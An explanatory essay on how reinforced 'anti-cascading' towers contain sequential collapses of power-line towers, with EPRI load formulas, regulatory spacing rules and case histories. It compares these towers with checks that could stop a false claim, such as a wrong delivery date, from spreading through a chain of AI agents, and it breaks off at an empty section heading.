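# Reinforced towers that stop power lines collapsing in sequence, and whether the same containment works between AI agents

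## Power lines, chains of AI agents and the question that joins them

An overhead power line carries high-voltage electricity along metal wires that hang from a row of towers. Because the wires connect the towers, one falling tower can pull down the next, and so on along the line. A series of failures in which each one causes the next, or makes it more likely, is called a cascade. Engineers limit cascades by placing a much stronger tower at intervals along the line, where the collapse should stop. Something similar can happen among AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out tasks and pass their results to one another. An error in one agent's output can become the starting point for the next agent's work. A few strong points among the agents might contain these errors the way strong towers contain a collapse, but they might not, because a message is very different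 from a pull on a wire.

### How a power line stands

England and Wales have almost 22,000 transmission towers on some 4,500 miles of line, or roughly one every 330 metres, according to *Everything you ever wanted to know about electricity pylons*, a public guide from the British grid operator National Grid. The stretch of wire between two towers is called a span. Insulators, strings of porcelain or toughened glass, hold the wire at each tower and keep the tower's steel from becoming live.

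Crews string the wire tight enough to keep it from sagging too close to the ground, so it is always under tension. The wires on both sides of a tower in the middle of a straight stretch pull hard on it, and the two pulls cancel.

The weight of the wire and any ice on it also presses down on the tower, and wind pushes it sideways. PJM's *Loading and Strength Requirements* (2016), a design document from a US grid operator, calls a force along the line a longitudinal load. On an undisturbed line, the longitudinal load on most towers is close to zero, however tight the wires are.

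Most towers can therefore be fairly light. On a suspension tower, the insulators hang straight down, and the wire runs past their lower ends into the next span. The tower supports the wire's weight and resists side wind, but it is weak against a pull along the line. Where the line ends or turns sharply, the pulls no longer cancel, so engineers use a heavier tower that anchors the wire. Its insulators lie almost level, in line with the wire. The wire from each side stops at the tower, and a loose loop of conductor carries the current across. PJM calls a tower a dead-end structure if it can stay up under full loading with every wire on one side broken.

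A suspension tower has no such reserve. *Cascading structural failures of towers in an electric power transmission line* (Dikshit, Dobson and Alipour, 2024) describes how a tower becomes more likely to fail when its neighbour falls, because the pull from that side disappears while the pull from the other side remains. If it does fail, the next tower is in the same position. The size of the unbalanced pull depends on the line, and engineers can calculate it. After Hurricane Michael in 2018, inspectors found that more than 100 towers had fallen in a chain reaction.

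In power systems, "cascade" also describes blackouts in which whole lines switch off one after another across a network. Dikshit and colleagues distinguish these from a cascade of towers, which happens within a single line. That line is out of service whether it has lost one tower or fifty, but a longer collapse needs more repair work.

### The reinforced tower

Making every tower strong enough to survive the loss of its neighbour would cost too much, according to *Longitudinal Load and Cascading Failure Risk Assessment (CASE)* (1997), from the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) in the United States. In EPRI's view, an economic design accepts the loss of a limited number of structures and protects the rest of the line. That limit is the containment boundary, and a utility can set a tighter one on a more important line.

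A reinforced tower is one way to enforce that limit, because it can withstand the full one-sided pull of the wires after its neighbours have fallen. In normal operation it holds up the wires like the towers around it and doesn't interrupt the current.

"Firebreak" is a useful but slightly inexact comparison for such a tower, because a firebreak stops a forest fire by leaving nothing to burn, while a reinforced tower stays in the path and takes the load. Engineers use other names. EPRI calls them stop, anchor and containment structures. The Spanish grid operator Redeia calls them "anti-cascading towers" and designs them for much higher loads than conventional suspension or tension towers, pv magazine reported. In Nebraska, the public utility builds "storm structures", also called cascade containment structures or stop-gap structures, according to T&D World's *NPPD's Storm Structures Withstand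 Severe Events* (2012).

### AI agents and what passes between them

A language model takes in text and produces text. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) use the word "agent" only for a system in which the model works in a loop. The system plans a step, acts, observes the result and repeats this until the task is done. "Plans" here means producing output that we would associate with planning if a person had produced it.

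Ordinary software around the model makes the loop possible by turning the model's text into actions and feeding the results back as text. It can also pause for a person's approval, and it connects the model to tools such as a web search, a database or a company's ordering system. An agent with an ordering tool can spend money itself instead of only recommending a purchase.

The context is the text the model works from at a given step: its instructions, the messages it has received and the results of earlier actions. Memory is a store outside the model that holds notes from earlier work, which the software can put back into the context. Either can contain a false statement, and nothing in the statement's form distinguishes it from the true ones around it.

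A group of agents is a multi-agent system if one of them can affect what another does or the information it has. The link between them may be a request in a fixed format, a message in plain language, or a file that both can read and write. In a handoff, one agent passes a task, message, file or permission to another across such a link.

One agent affects another through the meaning of its output, which is semantic coupling. A wire pulls physically on a tower whatever the tower is like, but a message has an effect only if the receiving agent uses it. In principle, that agent could ignore the message, query it or compare it with a record. According to *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), an earlier report from the same group, it typically does none of these and accepts the flawed input as a valid premise, where a human colleague might stop to check.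 An agent adopts a false claim when it repeats the claim as true or relies on it in its own output. Adoption is the nearest equivalent to the fall of a tower, though the likeness is loose because an agent that has adopted a false claim keeps working and shows no obvious fault.

Long chains of agents were still unusual in business in mid-2026. Reid and colleagues consulted online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups, and found that companies had many agents but seldom connected them deliberately. The main exception was software development, where one agent may divide a job among several others. Some customer-service systems passed a query from one agent to a more specialised one, but they included the whole original context, which left little room for misunderstanding.

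### A wrong delivery date

Suppose a pump maker buys motors from a supplier, and both firms use AI agents. The supplier's shipping record shows that an order of motors will leave the warehouse on 14 May and reach the pump maker on 28 May. The pump maker's planning agent asks for the delivery date, but the supplier's agent reads the wrong field and answers 14 May.

The planning agent cannot see the supplier's record. It enters 14 May, sets assembly to begin on 18 May, and hands the schedule to a third agent that has permission to buy things. The third agent orders housings and seals for that week and books a temporary crew. On 18 May the crew arrives, but the motors are still ten days away.

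Only the supplier's agent made a mistake. The planning agent drew up a reasonable schedule from the false date, and the ordering agent followed that schedule. The error began as a date, became part of a plan and ended as a set of purchases. If the schedule lists only "assembly from 18 May", it no longer contains the false date, so the ordering agent has nothing to check against a shipping record. The first handoff was also between two companies, so neither controls all three agents.

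Real failures follow much the same route. *From Spark to Fire*, a 2026 paper on teams of agents, is one of several works on how a local error spreads through messages and produces a wrong final result. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) traces the errors in 95 failed runs. Commonly, one agent forms a belief about its task and sends it to another agent, and the belief then leads to an action. A median of five recorded steps separated the origin of the error from the symptom. All 95 runs failed, so the figures don't measure how often a second agent catches a mistake and stops it from spreading.

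### Preventing the first failure and containing it

The pump maker could try to make wrong dates rarer, or it could try to limit the damage a wrong date can do. Line engineers call the first aim reliability and the second security. *Overhead transmission lines* (2017), the IEC's international design standard, defines reliability as the probability that a line does its job under given conditions for a given time, and security as the line's protection from a major collapse once a single component has failed. The standard treats reliability as probabilistic and security as deterministic. To design for security, engineers assume the first failure has happened, however unlikely it is, and work out what follows.

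Risk calculations also separate prevention from containment. Dikshit and colleagues use *p* for the yearly probability that a tower fails while its neighbours are intact, and *q* for the probability that it fails when a neighbour is damaged. Prevention lowers *p*, while containment lowers *q* or adds to the row a tower whose *q* is close to zero. In *Cascade failure mitigation*, a talk for line engineers, Rathbone (2026) also uses separate terms for the likelihood that a failure starts and the likelihood that it spreads.

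By the 1950s, better manufacturing and quality control had made broken wires and fittings much less common on American power lines. Many engineers concluded that such breaks were too rare to design for, and utilities built more and more lines with hardly any strength against longitudinal loads, so a failure that did occur could spread further. EPRI later counted at least 28 cascades in 35 years, with more than 3,000 structures lost. Storms set off some of them, but a sizable number happened under normal loading.

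For the delivery date, prevention means getting the supplier's agent to read the right field more often, while containment means limiting the damage when it reads the wrong one. The buyer could put a gate, a check that must pass before an action goes ahead, between the schedule and the purchases, so that no order was released until the carrier had confirmed the date. Somebody would still have to redo the schedule, but the company would have spent nothing. The comparison with towers suggests that the spoiled schedule is the accepted loss, like the few structures that fall before the collapse reaches the reinforced one.

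In the literature on agents, Reid and colleagues draw a slightly different distinction, between prevention controls, which act before the system fails, and recovery controls, which act once that failure is under way. A gate in front of the purchases could count as prevention under their definition, because it interrupts the process by which one agent's slip becomes a system failure. A line engineer would call it containment, because the first component has already failed. The comparison with towers requires the engineer's definition.

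### What the comparison has to settle

The question is whether a few much stronger points on a path of weaker ones limit the damage when the path carries meaning. On a power line, the damage is easy to measure by counting towers. Among agents, one can count how many adopt the false claim, but irreversible actions matter more. For example, ten agents with a wrong date in their notes may do less harm than one that has acted on that date and paid for a crew.

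Reinforced towers are effective because of two features of power lines that chains of agents don't automatically share. First, a collapse normally has to travel along the wires to reach the reinforced tower. Dikshit and colleagues describe an exception from December 1982, when wind threw a tower of a 500-kilovolt line in the western United States into a tower of the line beside it, and three more towers then fell on each line. A false date has many more ways to bypass a check, and could reach the ordering agent through a shared calendar that no gate covers. Second, a tower's designer can estimate the force of the pull it must survive. There is no comparable measure for a false claim, and the claim that gets past a check may be the one that looks most ordinary.

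No published work appears to develop the comparison between reinforced towers and barriers among AI agents, so each step from one to the other is an inference that neither field has made. In the closest work, a book chapter in *Looking Forward*, Xing and Lin (2025) mention the long study of cascading failures in power grids and propose checkpoints to stop untrustworthy outputs in one layer of an AI system from spreading to others, but they do not discuss towers. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) deals with agents that help run an electricity grid, where the danger is a blackout.

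*Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) borrows a different device, the circuit breaker, which automatically halts or slows activity when monitoring picks up a warning sign, such as a rapid rise in transactions between agents. A breaker triggered by such a rise would probably have missed the wrong delivery date, which was passed on in two routine messages sent at a normal pace.

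## How one fallen tower overloads the next

*Developing Security Loads* (Marais, 2024) describes a power line collapse that began with a shield wire, the thin wire strung above the conductors to protect them from lightning. Only two of its seven strands were fully intact, and it broke in a windstorm. The wooden pole beside the break bent too far and failed. A stay cable slipped because the springs inside its grip had corroded, and the insulators on an anchoring structure gave way. The collapse continued until it reached a tower designed to stop it.

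Most broken wires do far less damage. EPRI, where Marais works, hears of several broken wires every year but of a cascade only about once every two years. The outcome depends on how hard the remaining wires pull on the next tower and how much of that pull the tower can withstand.

### The first few seconds

When a wire breaks on one side of a suspension tower, the full pull from the other side takes a moment to reach the tower. *Applying Shock Damping to the Problem of Transmission Line Cascades* (Peabody, 2004) shows how the force changed during a full-scale EPRI test published in 1978. Before the break, the insulator hung straight down and carried only the weight of the wire. When the wire broke, the insulator began to swing towards the intact span, and its tension briefly fell almost to zero. After about 0.4 seconds it had swung into line with the wire, which pulled it taut and produced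 a first peak in tension. The middle of the span kept falling until about 1.2 seconds, when it reached its lowest point and produced a second peak.

The swinging then dies away, and the wire settles at a steady pull that engineers call the residual static load. This load is lower than the tension before the break because two changes have slackened the wire. The insulator now lies along the line and adds its length to the span, and the tower has bent towards the intact side.

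Healy and Wright measured both the peak and the steady load from a broken wire on a new line in Pennsylvania in 1926, in the oldest such tests that Peabody found. The conductor's tension was about 4,500 pounds before the break. The load on the insulator then peaked at an average of about 6,600 pounds over four tests and settled at about 2,700. A tower that could hold the steady load for weeks might still fail in the first second or two after the break.

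The peak varies from line to line, and ranged from 0.7 to 2 times the everyday tension in EPRI's tests of 2021 to 2023, according to Marais. The weight of the wire, the length of the span and the tension mattered most. A heavy wire strung loosely over a long span gave the highest peak relative to its tension. The length of the insulator had a weak effect on the peak, although a longer insulator lowers the steady load.

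### From one tower to the next

When a whole tower falls, the tension in every wire between it and the next tower drops to nearly nothing, even if no wire has broken. All the wires on the next tower's far side then pull on it together. Marais treats the steady load as the main danger at this stage, whereas the sudden peak matters most after a single wire breaks.

If the neighbouring tower falls, the collapse continues along the line. Even if the tower holds, it bends and its insulators swing towards the intact span, which loses some of its tension. The tower at the far end of that span then has a weaker pull on one side than on the other, but this imbalance is smaller than the first.

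Peabody found only one cascade with a documented speed. In 1966 a Danish line lost 167 towers over 50 kilometres in about ten minutes, or one tower every three to four seconds. Engineers worked out the timing from the circuit breakers on other lines that the falling line crossed. The collapse began near one end, at a tower where the line turned, and stopped where a tower fell into a gorge. Apparently the rough ground held the wires well enough to save the next tower. Nobody could have intervened at that speed, so anything that could stop the collapse had to be in place already.

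### Why the pull weakens with distance

Power line wires store energy because they are stretched tight and hang high above the ground. A break releases some of that energy into the line. Swinging insulators, bending towers and slackening spans absorb it, so less is left to load the towers further along.

The material of the towers also matters. Steel can bend a long way without breaking, and it absorbs energy as it bends. Marais notes that a wooden pole snaps suddenly and releases a large amount of energy, which helps the collapse continue.

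In 1997, Kempner used a model line at about 1/23 scale to test the effect of distance, in work that Peabody reviews. Each model tower had a mechanical fuse that let it drop to the ground when the load became too great. The impact on the first tower still standing got smaller as more towers fell.

### EPRI's calculation

The CASE method, which EPRI published in 1997, quantifies this weakening. An engineer chooses the type of first failure and the weather, calculates the pull on each tower in turn, and compares it with the tower's strength. The first tower that can withstand the pull is the critical containment structure, where the collapse should end.

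The calculation numbers the towers outwards from the first failure, so *N* = 1 is the nearest. It starts with the load decrement, δ, which sets how much the load drops between one tower and the next:

δ(N) = e^(−N/3)

The decrement gets smaller with distance, so the drops get smaller too. The next quantity is the response coefficient, Y, a measure of how strongly each tower feels the failure. It starts at 100 and shrinks at every step:

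Y(1) = 100, and Y(N) = Y(N−1) × e^(−δ(N−1))

The load factor, F, also depends on how tightly the wire is strung. The measure of tightness is the span/sag ratio, the length of the span divided by the distance the wire dips in the middle:

F(N) = √(Y(N) ÷ span/sag ratio)

The pull on the tower is F times the tension in the wire before the failure. Two corrections then reduce this pull, one for insulator swing and one for tower flexibility.

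EPRI's worked example uses steel poles 1,000 feet apart. On an ordinary day, each conductor has a tension of 5,293 pounds and sags 25.93 feet, so the span/sag ratio is 38.57. For the first pole, F is the square root of 100 ÷ 38.57, or 1.61. The corrections are 0.95 for the insulators and 0.78 for the flexible pole. If one conductor breaks, the load on the first pole is 5,293 × 1.61 × 0.95 × 0.78, or 6,306 pounds before rounding.

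EPRI's load-to-strength ratios imply that a pole can withstand about 3,800 pounds. The table gives the load from one broken conductor in three kinds of weather.

| Pole, counted from the break | Ordinary day (lb) | 70 mph wind, no ice (lb) | Half an inch of ice, with wind (lb) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6,306 | 9,154 | 14,060 |
| 2 | 4,407 | 6,398 | 9,826 |
| 3 | 3,409 (holds) | 4,949 | 7,602 |
| 4 | 2,837 | 4,118 | 6,324 |
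| 5 | 2,486 | 3,609 (holds) | 5,543 |
| 10 | 1,898 | 2,755 | 4,231 |

On an ordinary day, the first two poles fall and the third holds. The collapse stops at the first pole that holds, so the figures below it in the same column don't apply.

The third pole narrowly holds, loaded to 90 per cent of its strength, but EPRI can predict a steel pole's strength only to within about 10 per cent. On a cold day the third pole would be loaded to 95 per cent. For that case EPRI recommends assuming that it will fail and relying on the fourth, which would be loaded to 79 per cent.

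The single-conductor figures may also be too optimistic. If a fallen pole takes the tension out of all its wires, as Marais describes, the better guide is EPRI's most severe case, in which all three conductors and both shield wires lose tension together. The third pole would then have to withstand 12,824 pounds on an ordinary day, and none of the first ten poles would hold.

Other tests give different loads. Kempner concluded that, to lose no more than four structures on each side of a break, single poles should withstand 71 per cent of the original wire tension and lattice towers 82 per cent. In EPRI's example, the load on the fifth pole is only 47 per cent of the tension. Marais's preliminary formula, fitted to 61 recent test results, gives a lower load for the same example. The peak is about 3,500 pounds on the first pole, which that pole would survive, though this is slightly below the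 range that the tests measured. The loads in the table could be much too high or much too low. The evidence that the load falls with distance is stronger.

### If the third tower holds

According to EPRI's summary of a rule in the American Society of Civil Engineers' 1991 guide to loads on power lines, there will be no cascade if the third structure from the first failure does not fail. The designer then has to work out how strong the third structure must be once the first and second have fallen.

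The rule relies on the loss of energy as the first two towers collapse. In EPRI's formula, the load drops by 30 per cent from the first tower to the second and by another 23 per cent from the second to the third, which leaves it at a little over half the load on the first. The next two drops are smaller, at 17 and 12 per cent, and the drop from the ninth tower to the tenth is under 3 per cent. If the third tower is too weak, the fourth and fifth may well be too.

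The rule is also partly a matter of definition. According to Peabody, engineers typically call a collapse a "cascade" when more than two or three structures fall in one direction from the first failure. If the third tower holds, only two have fallen, which is not a cascade by the stricter version of that definition.

A collapse along the line ends at any tower that can withstand the load. That doesn't have to be the third tower, and the utility chooses which one it should be. EPRI lists three considerations: the importance of the line, how many spare structures the utility keeps in stock, and how long it can manage without the line.

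### Why designers left out the broken wire

The rule requires designers to assume that a wire will break, which many American designers had stopped doing. A 1960 survey by the American Institute of Electrical Engineers called the possibility "so remote that it is uneconomical to design for broken conductors". These designers were wrong to also treat the damage from a break as negligible, because one break could destroy a hundred towers on a line with little longitudinal strength.

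In January 1975, a cascade in Wisconsin brought down 262 structures over 103 kilometres. The line, built in 1971 for $4.1 million, was essentially a total loss. That winter's failures led EPRI to fund the full-scale tests published in 1978. In 1990, a cast-iron fitting in an insulator string broke on a line in Iowa, and 69 structures fell. The following year, a storm brought down another 116 structures on the same line and 269 on a second line. EPRI set up the CASE project after these and other cascades.

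The American cascades that EPRI counted brought down an average of over 100 structures each. There were probably more cascades than EPRI counted, since Peabody found that most never appear in published work.

### The chance that a neighbour falls

CASE gives a yes-or-no result for each tower, whereas Dikshit and colleagues estimated how likely a tower is to fall. They built a computer model of a 500-kilovolt tower and checked it against a test in which engineers had loaded a real tower until it failed. They then simulated winds of up to 100 metres per second, with 100 runs at each speed, both for an undamaged tower and for one with broken conductors. They weighted the results by how often hurricane winds of each speed reach Miami Beach, Florida.

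With the wind straight across the line, the yearly probability of failure came out at 8 per cent for a tower with intact neighbours (the *p* introduced earlier) and 15 per cent for one with a failed neighbour (*q*). In the model, each tower first fails independently with probability *p*. The damage then spreads from every fallen tower, with each new neighbour failing with probability *q*, until one holds or the collapse reaches a reinforced tower, which the model assumes cannot fail.

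The chance that exactly *r* more towers fall in one direction, according to Dikshit and colleagues, is

q^r × (1 − q)

To find the chance of a given number of further falls in one direction, multiply by *q* for each tower that falls and by 1 − *q* for the one that holds. If the section has only *M* towers left before the reinforced one, the chance that all of them fall is q^M. With *q* at 0.15, the chance that no more towers fall in that direction is 85 per cent, that exactly one does is 13 per cent, and that exactly two do is 2 per cent. Towers standing between two fallen ones can be brought down from either end, and the formula for them allows for both.

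The researchers applied this to a line of 25 towers, with a reinforced tower at each end and 23 ordinary ones between. Damage spreading between towers added an average of 0.6 fallen towers a year. The wind alone would fell about 1.8 (23 times 0.08), so it causes most of the collapses in this model.

That is a long way from the cascades in the American record. Rathbone uses similar reasoning to calculate the expected length of a cascade as 1 + P + P² + P³ and so on, where P is the chance that the failure spreads at each pole. If P is 0.15, the average is about 1.2 poles. P would have to be 0.99 for the average to reach 100 poles. EPRI counted only the collapses that spread, so its record doesn't give the odds that a typical failure will spread. It does show that on some lines, in some conditions, nearly every tower fell once its neighbour had fallen.

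### When a storm loads every tower

The figure for spreading damage is probably low in large part because Dikshit and colleagues assume that the wind at each tower is independent of the wind at the others, and calculate *q* from the winds of the whole year. A tower whose neighbour has just blown down is usually standing in the same storm, so its chance of failing at that moment is likely much higher than the yearly figure.

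As an extreme example, suppose that in 15 per cent of years a storm is strong enough to bring down every tower with a fallen neighbour, and that in other years no such tower falls. The yearly *q* is still 0.15. If the winds at each tower were independent, the chance that a first failure brings down ten more towers in one direction would be 0.15 to the tenth power, or about six in a billion. With the shared storm it is 15 per cent, even if a first failure is no more likely in a stormy year than in a calm one.

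Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which several parts fail together because they share a weakness or the same event hits them all. A long collapse in a storm can combine the two processes. The storm overloads some towers directly and leaves the rest with too little spare strength to survive the loss of a neighbour.

Dikshit and colleagues acknowledge the assumption about wind and two other simplifications. Their model leaves out the sudden peak after a wire breaks and the way a falling tower can drag its neighbour down. Both omissions make *q* too low. But they also chose one of the places most exposed to hurricanes and the most damaging wind direction, which makes both probabilities higher than on most lines.

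EPRI's table shows the same effect of weather. In the ice case, the tension in each conductor rises from 5,293 to 11,472 pounds, and the load on every pole more than doubles. The steel is as strong as before, but the added load uses up its spare strength all along the line. Four poles fall before one holds in the 70 mph wind, while all ten fall under ice and wind. In 1998, EPRI applied the method to a real Tennessee Valley Authority line and again found that a cascade was likely in the more severe combinations of first failure and weather.

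The load in the EPRI formula levels off at about 28 per cent of the load on the first pole. For the iced line that is just under 4,000 pounds, slightly more than an ordinary pole can withstand. By this calculation, even if the line were extended beyond ten poles, the collapse would continue until it reached a stronger structure.

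## The reinforced tower: how it is built, what the rules ask and how it has performed

Pairs of wooden poles ordinarily support the 230-kilovolt line between Columbus and Grand Island in Nebraska. Each of the line's reinforced supports has five poles and steel cables anchored in the ground. The utility, Nebraska Public Power District (NPPD), finished installing eight of them in the autumn of 2002, according to *Nebraska Public Power District Minimizes Damage to Transmission System*, an account by the US federal disaster agency, FEMA.

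### How the tower holds

Scott Walz, an NPPD line superintendent, described in T&D World how a crew builds one. The linemen assemble the five poles and install the ground anchors. They run guy cables from the structure to the anchors in both directions along the line and set the tension with adjustable grips. They also cut each wire and fasten the two ends to the structure separately, which linemen call dead-ending. The work takes six or seven people about four days.

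Suppose the line runs from east to west and every tower to the east falls. The wires on the west side pull the structure westwards with nothing to balance them. The guys on the east side carry that pull into the ground. If the collapse comes from the west, the guys on the west side do the same. The structure needs both sets because nobody knows where the first tower will fall.

A reinforced tower is also much stiffer than its neighbours. According to EPRI, a pull of 1,000 pounds along the line moves an ordinary steel pole or two-pole wooden frame 12 to 60 inches at the height of the wires. The same pull moves a dead-end structure half an inch to 6 inches, and guyed poles are about as stiff. Because the reinforced tower hardly moves, the wires stay tight on the side where the towers are still standing. The next tower is therefore still pulled almost equally from both sides, and the collapse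 ends.

Because a dead-end structure is stiff, it gets almost none of the load reduction that an ordinary tower gets from bending and from its swinging insulators. In EPRI's formula, the two correction factors that normally reduce the load both rise to about 1. In the worked example from the previous section, this raises the load that one broken conductor puts on the nearest structure from 6,306 pounds to about 8,500.

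The designer has to plan for the loss of every wire on one side. The 1997 edition of the National Electrical Safety Code (NESC), the main US safety code for power lines, which EPRI quotes, required a structure to withstand the combined tension of all the wires only where the line ends. For a dead-end structure with wires on both sides, it required only enough strength for the difference between the two pulls, which is normally small. A tower that has to stop a collapse needs far more. On EPRI's example line, the three conductors together pull with almost 16,000 pounds on an ordinary day and more than 34,000 under ice and wind, and the two shield wires add to that. An ordinary pole on the line can withstand about 3,800 pounds. Designers also multiply the calculated load by a safety margin, which PJM calls a load factor.

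To get this strength without guys, NPPD's engineers sometimes advise a lattice steel tower with heavy foundations. The pull then tends to tip the tower over, lifting the legs on one side and pushing those on the other into the ground, and the foundations have to resist both. A cheaper option is an ordinary suspension tower with extra guys along the line. This can often serve as a stop structure if the soil and land use allow it, according to the American Society of Civil Engineers' 1991 guide, which EPRI summarises.

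Guy wires need land on both sides of the tower, and they need inspection. In the windstorm collapse that Marais described, corrosion let a stay cable slip. A guyed tower with a corroded grip may be little stronger than the towers it is supposed to protect.

### What the rules ask

IEC 60826 is the international standard for line design. Its 2003 edition proposed an anti-cascading support at every tenth position as an additional security measure, according to *Effect of the Design Resistance of Structures* (Naouali, Langlois and Légeron, 2015). The IEC replaced that edition in February 2017, and the current one still has a separate set of security requirements.

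The California Public Utilities Commission's *Decision No. 73813* (1968), which covers tower lines and lines of 300,000 volts or more, requires that the failure of one support not cause more than ten others to fail in succession. If the towers are much weaker along the line than across it, the utility must also add guy wires along the line, using steel strand at least 5/16 of an inch thick.

The limit of ten came from the industry. Southern California Edison asked for new rules because the old ones had no standards specifically for extra-high-voltage lines. Other utilities, the commission's staff and the electrical workers' union reviewed the draft. Nobody protested, and the commission held no hearing and gave no reason in its decision for choosing ten.

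That limit appears to have stayed in place ever since. The online version of the California Public Utilities Commission's *General Order 95*, which contains the limit, dates its section on tower lines to the 1968 revision. In 2024 Southern California Edison petitioned to replace the single safety factor used in strength calculations with one factor for uncertain loads and another for uncertain materials, according to the commission's *Proposed Changes to General Order 95's Design Methodology*. The commission's *Proposed Revisions to General Order 95* (2025) would change more than twenty rules, but not the ten-tower limit.

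The NESC was much vaguer. In 1997 it recommended structures with strength along the line at "reasonable intervals". EPRI objected that the code did not define a reasonable interval or explain how to work out the strength, so each designer had to decide both.

Wisconsin, where the 1975 cascade happened, adds its own distance limit to the national code. For lines of 300 kilovolts and above, the state's administrative code requires that a cascade affect no more than a segment of 6 to 10 miles. A utility can comply by building full dead-end structures at suitable intervals, or by using flexible towers that absorb enough energy as they fail to limit the collapse equally well.

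The last column gives the largest number of ordinary towers that each rule allows between two reinforced ones, assuming that towers stand 1,000 feet apart, as in EPRI's example.

| Rule | Requirement | Ordinary towers between reinforced ones |
|---|---|---|
| IEC, 2003 edition | A reinforced support at every tenth position | 9 |
| California | No more than ten further failures | 11 |
| Wisconsin | A segment of no more than 6 to 10 miles | About 31 to 52 |
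| NESC, 1997 edition | "Reasonable intervals" | No figure |

On this line, Wisconsin's rule would allow a collapse three to five times as long as California's. Neither figure is obviously wrong, since the acceptable loss varies from line to line. A utility can also calculate the interval between reinforced towers from the cost of the towers and of repairs.

The California figure in the table assumes that an ordinary tower falls first, but the rule doesn't exclude cases where a reinforced tower does. The collapse could then spread through the sections on both sides. To lose no more than ten other towers, the designer could put only five ordinary towers in each section, instead of eleven. Such a failure is plausible. EPRI's most severe type of first failure includes the loss of a dead-end or angle structure, and the Danish collapse of 1966 began at a tower where the line turned.

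Reinforced towers normally stand on straight stretches of line, according to a summary of a design guide from the research group CEATI, published by NRECA, the association of US rural electricity co-operatives. Towers at sharp bends already anchor the wires, so they can divide a line into sections without extra construction. Under Wisconsin's rule, designers are to consider the distance between existing dead-end and heavy angle structures.

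### Nebraska's storm structures

NPPD began building its storm structures in about 1997. A committee of engineers, control-centre staff, operators and linemen had been discussing how to stop storms from taking down long stretches of line. At first the utility put a structure every 7 to 9 miles on long straight sections, but it later shortened the interval to 5 to 7 miles.

NPPD based the shorter interval on its repair capacity. It wanted enough crews and materials to restore power within a week of a storm, and worked out how many miles of line a crew could rebuild in that time. It keeps most of its spare poles and crossarms at one centre in York, Nebraska. With towers 1,000 feet apart, a section of 5 to 7 miles would contain about 25 to 36 ordinary supports, far more than California's rule would allow.

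By 2012 the utility had more than 230 storm structures on about 5,000 miles of line, or roughly one every 22 miles, and only four lines still needed them. The average spacing is much longer than 7 miles, probably because short lines and lines with many bends need fewer of these structures.

Within a year, in the summer of 2003, extreme winds and tornadoes brought down five of the ordinary two-pole supports on the Columbus to Grand Island line and started a cascade that ended at one of the new structures. FEMA reasonably concluded that the cascade would probably have continued without that structure, but its account doesn't give the total number of supports lost or the distance to the next point where the collapse might have stopped.

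A few years later, two ice storms hit central Nebraska about a week apart. Rain fell for 30 hours and froze on every surface, and steel towers 119 feet tall crumpled. Walz wrote that NPPD could easily have lost a 60-mile section of line if it had not installed storm structures. He did not say how much line it lost, so his account can't be used to work out how much the structures saved.

The most precise claim comes from Walz, who says a containment structure limited the damage from a cascade started by a tornado in 2010 to 18 miles of line instead of 45. NPPD said it was building these structures every 7 to 9 miles, so if this line had them at that spacing, the damage must have extended past at least one. The tornado may have knocked down towers in several sections directly, the line may have had fewer structures than usual, or one structure may have failed and the next one held. We can't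 tell which from Walz's account, and the three explanations have very different implications for the design.

Marais's windstorm collapse also ended at a tower designed to stop it. Together with the Nebraska cases of 2003 and 2010, that makes three reported successes, which are too few to show that such towers are reliable. A type of tower that held only 37 per cent of the time would still hold three times in a row about 5 per cent of the time. To rule out a hold rate below 95 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, engineers would need 59 successes without a failure.

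The three cases aren't a random sample either. A utility has a reason to report that its own structure worked, and FEMA had helped pay for the ones in Nebraska. When a reinforced tower fails, the public record may describe a long cascade without mentioning that one of the fallen towers was meant to stop it. Peabody found that most cascades never appear in the published record.

In 1997, before Nebraska's programme was under way, EPRI wrote that utilities had used stop structures and storm guys extensively, but that past experience had led people to question how well they worked. It did not describe that experience, so a case-by-case comparison with the successes isn't possible. EPRI also noted that narrow strips of land and public opposition had made such structures harder to build, and suggested developing devices that absorb energy instead.

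### Simulating the collapse

Since real collapses are rare, engineers also test their designs on computers. Many of these models leave out how the reinforced tower could fail. Naouali and colleagues simulated a line of 16 steel poles after every wire had broken at one end. At the other end, they fixed the wires to points that could not move instead of modelling the dead-end tower. Dikshit and colleagues assumed that a reinforced tower cannot fail. Both choices are sensible for studying the ordinary towers, but neither study can give the chance that the reinforced one holds.

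Elewit, the technology subsidiary of the Spanish grid operator Redeia, worked with the software company Akselos to simulate what happens to an anti-cascading tower when one or more of its neighbours collapse, pv magazine reported. Designers normally check towers with steady loads. The simulation added the sudden peaks in load and the vibrations of a collapse, and followed how the forces moved through the structure.

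Redeia concluded that its existing design standards were sufficient. This is useful support, but pv magazine's report gives no loads or safety margins, and Redeia was checking its own towers. The result also applies only to towers in the condition the engineers modelled, and a simulation of sound steel can't reveal a corroded fitting on a particular tower.

### Québec after the ice storm

From 5 to 9 January 1998, freezing rain covered southern Québec in up to 110 millimetres of ice. Hydro-Québec had to replace 1,500 towers and 17,000 poles, according to its *Twenty years ago, Québec was battered by an ice storm* (2018). The company says its system was three times as strong as the standards of the time required.

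Hydro-Québec then built anti-cascading towers and buried some lines, according to Canadian Geographic's *Lessons learned from the ice storm of 1998* (2023). The article doesn't give the number of towers or their spacing. The company's own review doesn't mention them, although it reports that Hydro-Québec rebuilt more than 900 kilometres of line to much stricter criteria. This is good evidence that a large utility considered the towers worth building after a disaster, but it doesn't show that they have stopped any collapses.

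Such towers would also have saved only some of the 1,500. Ice that thick produces common-cause failures, in which the ice alone brings down several towers, and a reinforced tower can't prevent those. It protects towers that could have carried the ice but would have fallen when a neighbouring tower did. Hydro-Québec's figures don't separate the two groups.

Even when a reinforced tower stops a collapse, the line is out of service. FEMA states that the purpose in Nebraska was to limit the damage, not to prevent the loss of power. Customers benefit later, when crews have a few miles of line to rebuild instead of dozens.

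In Québec, nearly 1.4 million households were without electricity at the height of the crisis, and the last customer got power back a month after the storm began. Crews built a temporary high-voltage line to supply the Montréal area in two weeks, a job that would normally take three to four months.

Hydro-Québec has since added loops to its network, including a 735-kilovolt loop in the Montérégie region and a 315-kilovolt loop in downtown Montréal. A loop gives electricity more than one path to the same place, so customers can keep their supply while crews repair a fallen line. This works only if the second path also survives the storm, and it doesn't limit how much of the first line collapses.

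## How an error passes from one agent to the next

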